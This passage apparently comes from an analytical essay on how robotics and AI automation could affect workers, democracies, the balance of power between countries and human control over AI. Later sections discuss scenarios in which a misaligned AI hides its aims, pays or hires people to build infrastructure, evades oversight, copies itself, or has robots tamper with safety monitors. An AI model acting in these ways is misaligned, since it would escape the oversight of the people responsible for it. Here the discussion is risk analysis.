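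Davidson and Hadshar describe much the same arrangement, in which workers wear cameras and follow an AI's directions, as the first stage of an industrial explosion. They estimate how much such workers would produce, while Bricken describes what their lives would be like, so both could be right. Higher pay wouldn't resolve Bricken's complaint. Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses already have to keep pace with machines.

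Douglas thinks robots lag mainly because nobody has recorded physical work as thoroughly as people have recorded programming on the internet. If he is right, collecting the data faster would let companies end the bad decade sooner, but workers would also sooner have no physical jobs to fall back on.

### Governments that don't need their citizens

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and fight. Binder argues that this need has given citizens leverage over their rulers, and that full automation would end it. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do, and he writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

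Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. Those forces may turn on a government that harms the population they come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Economic competition has also pushed rulers to educate their people, which helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations. Tom Davidson similarly argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that industrialisation made an educated, free population an advantage to a country, and that AI might reverse that. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, warns that the unusual conditions that sustained modern democracy may not last.

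Much of this could happen without robots. Software that did most office work could replace a large part of the income that governments tax, and software can also read everybody's messages. Robots matter to this argument mainly because they can supply force. A government can't break up a crowd or hold a presidential palace with software alone.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for physical AI safety, argue that an automated army would make coups easier because only a few people at the top would have to agree, instead of thousands. For example, if one officer could command 100 armed robots, a force of 10,000 robots would need only 100 officers.

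No army is close to that. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence so far of what military robots can do. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties there, and in July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken Russian soldiers prisoner using only drones and ground robots. But people steered those machines remotely, and others armed and repaired them. Software already guides some drones through the last part of an attack, when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, which makes the pilot's job easier but doesn't replace the pilot. Drones have moved many soldiers away from the front, but those soldiers can still refuse an order.

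The weakest step in this argument is the claim that governments listen to citizens because they depend on their labour. Retired people earn no wages to tax and don't fight, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that law, ownership and political habits decide who gains from wealth that needs few workers. Binder himself expects the main constraints on sharing the gains to be political rather than physical.

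The comparison with oil states is better evidence that citizens could lose their political voice than that they would become poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on jobs and subsidies while allowing their people little political say.

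Kulveit and colleagues answer the examples of Norway and the pensioners by arguing that laws and elections work only because human officials, judges and soldiers carry them out. If machines did that work, a government could hold an election and ignore the result. This is a serious reply, but a democracy that automated its army would begin with elected leaders in charge of it. Somebody would have to seize power illegally, and many people in courts, parliament and the civil service could try to stop them. The argument is stronger for countries whose rulers already face few such checks.

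### Whether one country could pull ahead

Automation could also change the balance of power between countries. Binder points out that a state with few people but an automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous state without one. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. If a country that made a quarter of the world's output quadrupled its production while output elsewhere stayed the same, its share would rise to 57%.

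Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. That depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. If every country's output eventually doubles once a year, the leader's relative lead stops growing once the others reach that rate. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the relative lead keeps growing. The table compares two countries whose economies are the same size at first, but one begins its rapid growth two years before the other.

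| Years since the second country started | Leader's advantage if output doubles every year | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 30 times |

The acceleration in the last column couldn't continue for long, because output would become infinite five years after a country started. But a few years of it might be enough to give that country military dominance. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for such dominance.

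They also discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage, and whether one could win the race to build industry even if it lost the race to build the most capable AI. One plausible reason for an advantage is that such governments can hold down consumption and override objections to new mines and factories. In the one-good economy used earlier, 80% of output is left after subtracting inputs, and replacing worn machinery takes 10% of output. A country that consumes half of that 80% grows at a rate of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year, while one that consumes a quarter of it grows at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Growth compounds continuously, so if the two countries start equal, the one that consumes less produces e^((0.5 − 0.3) × 5), or about 2.7 times, as much after five years. Hiebert, in *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, adds that open societies will find public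 anxiety about intelligent robots harder to manage.

Authoritarian rule has drawbacks too. A government that directs investment to loyal companies may end up with the wrong factories, and a ruler who fears a coup may not want to give generals an army of robots.

The weakest part of the argument for a lasting lead is its assumption that other countries would let the leader get so far ahead. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those are large conditions, because the leader would probably need imported gears, chips or machine tools in the early years, and having four times a rival's factory output would not protect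 it from that rival's nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI would still need people

The argument about control is that robots could free an AI with goals its makers did not intend from its dependence on people. Today, such an AI would need people to supply electricity and chips and to make repairs, so it would soon stop running if it killed them or lost their cooperation. If robots could do that work, the AI would no longer have this reason to keep people alive, and people could no longer stop it by refusing to do the work.

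Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep expanding after every human had died. It would need to run mines, power stations and chip factories as well as data centres. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

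Cotra expects better software to make existing robot bodies much more useful, and expects companies to automate chip production because it would be profitable. Lee is more worried about wear. If an elbow motor fails after a week, the robot isn't economical, however good its controller is. He also thinks factories depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. He believes that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

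They also discussed an easier milestone, in which robots did most of the work and AI directed the remaining people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough. Lee thought the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because small jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work still needs someone on site.

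Most humanoid robots deployed in 2026 do one task in one place, which supports Lee's view of the next few years. This is weaker evidence about the next 20 years. Lee relies partly on the slow spread of delivery robots and driverless cars, but learned controllers may improve faster than those machines did.

But the argument's weakest step is assuming that dependence gives people much control. An AI could need people's labour without needing their goodwill, just as an occupying army can live for years on food grown by people who hate it. Before power station staff would cut off an AI's electricity, they would have to recognise the danger, agree to act and accept a blackout that also hit hospitals. If the AI hid its aims and paid them well, they might never try. Dependence also deters only a system that plans ahead and values its own survival.

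Robots could weaken other forms of control before AI became self-sufficient. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or changing a fleet might require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes one by one. They also warn that robots could alter their own hardware to remove safety limits. Engineers place a certified monitor around a learned controller to protect people from faulty software, but even a sealed monitor would be vulnerable to tampering if another robot could open it.

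People could also forget how to do the work. Alt and colleagues compare the problem to cities built around cars, which planners now struggle to change back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some early evidence from medicine, a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it.

### Harm without robots

AI could do enormous harm without a robot workforce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that might let AI systems escape control, including making long-term plans, deceiving people, evading oversight and copying themselves to other computers. None of these requires a body. A system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against people, and access to something important, such as a power grid or a bank. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems could not yet operate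 independently for long enough to escape control. AI agents can now work unaided for much longer. Experts still disagree about the risk; some consider human extinction plausible, while others dismiss it.

An AI could hire people to do physical work for it. It might steal or earn money online, then pay one person to rent a building and another to install computers there, without either knowing who employed them. It could also persuade people to help it willingly. The arrival of robots is therefore a poor threshold for deciding when AI becomes dangerous. Robots matter more to whether an AI could permanently do without people.

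Criminals already use generative AI to get people to act for them. In early 2024 fraudsters used fake video of senior colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking. Manipulation can also be slow and personal. Some AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and some studies link frequent use to greater loneliness.

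These harms can spread faster than any harm from robots, because a criminal can copy a program at almost no cost. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Makers of humanoid robots would need years just to get enough gears to grow that fast. Harm from a robot may be permanent, whereas a bank can sometimes recover stolen money and a company can restore its computers. But an attack on a hospital's computers can also kill people. On present evidence, people do more deliberate harm with generative AI than with robots, and the largest risks from robots are still forecasts.

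### Proposals that conflict

*Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax might miss a lot of robot work unless it also covered controllers that run inside the robot and produce movements instead of text. Patel objected more broadly on his podcast that burdensome rules could drive companies abroad or into the black market.

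Kulveit and colleagues identify a more basic problem with relying on the state to share the wealth. If most people live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them at the same time as they lose their leverage over the government. Widespread ownership of companies might be safer, because an official could not stop a dividend as easily as a benefit payment, but shareholders would still need courts that enforced their rights.

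Some proposals conflict. Douglas suggested investing heavily in robotics to shorten the decade in which AI has taken office jobs but can't yet produce physical abundance. A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, suggested banning robots that could repair power lines or replace servers, so that computers would still need people. A ban would keep people in some dangerous jobs, and a country that refused to join it could gain a large economic advantage. It would also provide little safety if an AI could hire the repair crews.

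Alt and colleagues want researchers to test advanced robots for dangerous behaviour, using real machines because AI models may learn to recognise a simulation. They accept that better tests could also help companies build more capable robots, and propose publishing selectively to limit this. They are founding a laboratory to do such work, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Governments could also limit which systems an AI may control, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such restrictions cost money and may reduce the benefits of AI. Armed robots are the clearest case for a strict limit. A law could require several people from separate institutions to approve their use, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide by refusing orders. Military rivalry would discourage governments from requiring this approval, because a commander who waits for it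 may lose to one who doesn't. Rivalry is a much weaker excuse for skipping approval when a government wants to use the robots against its own citizens.
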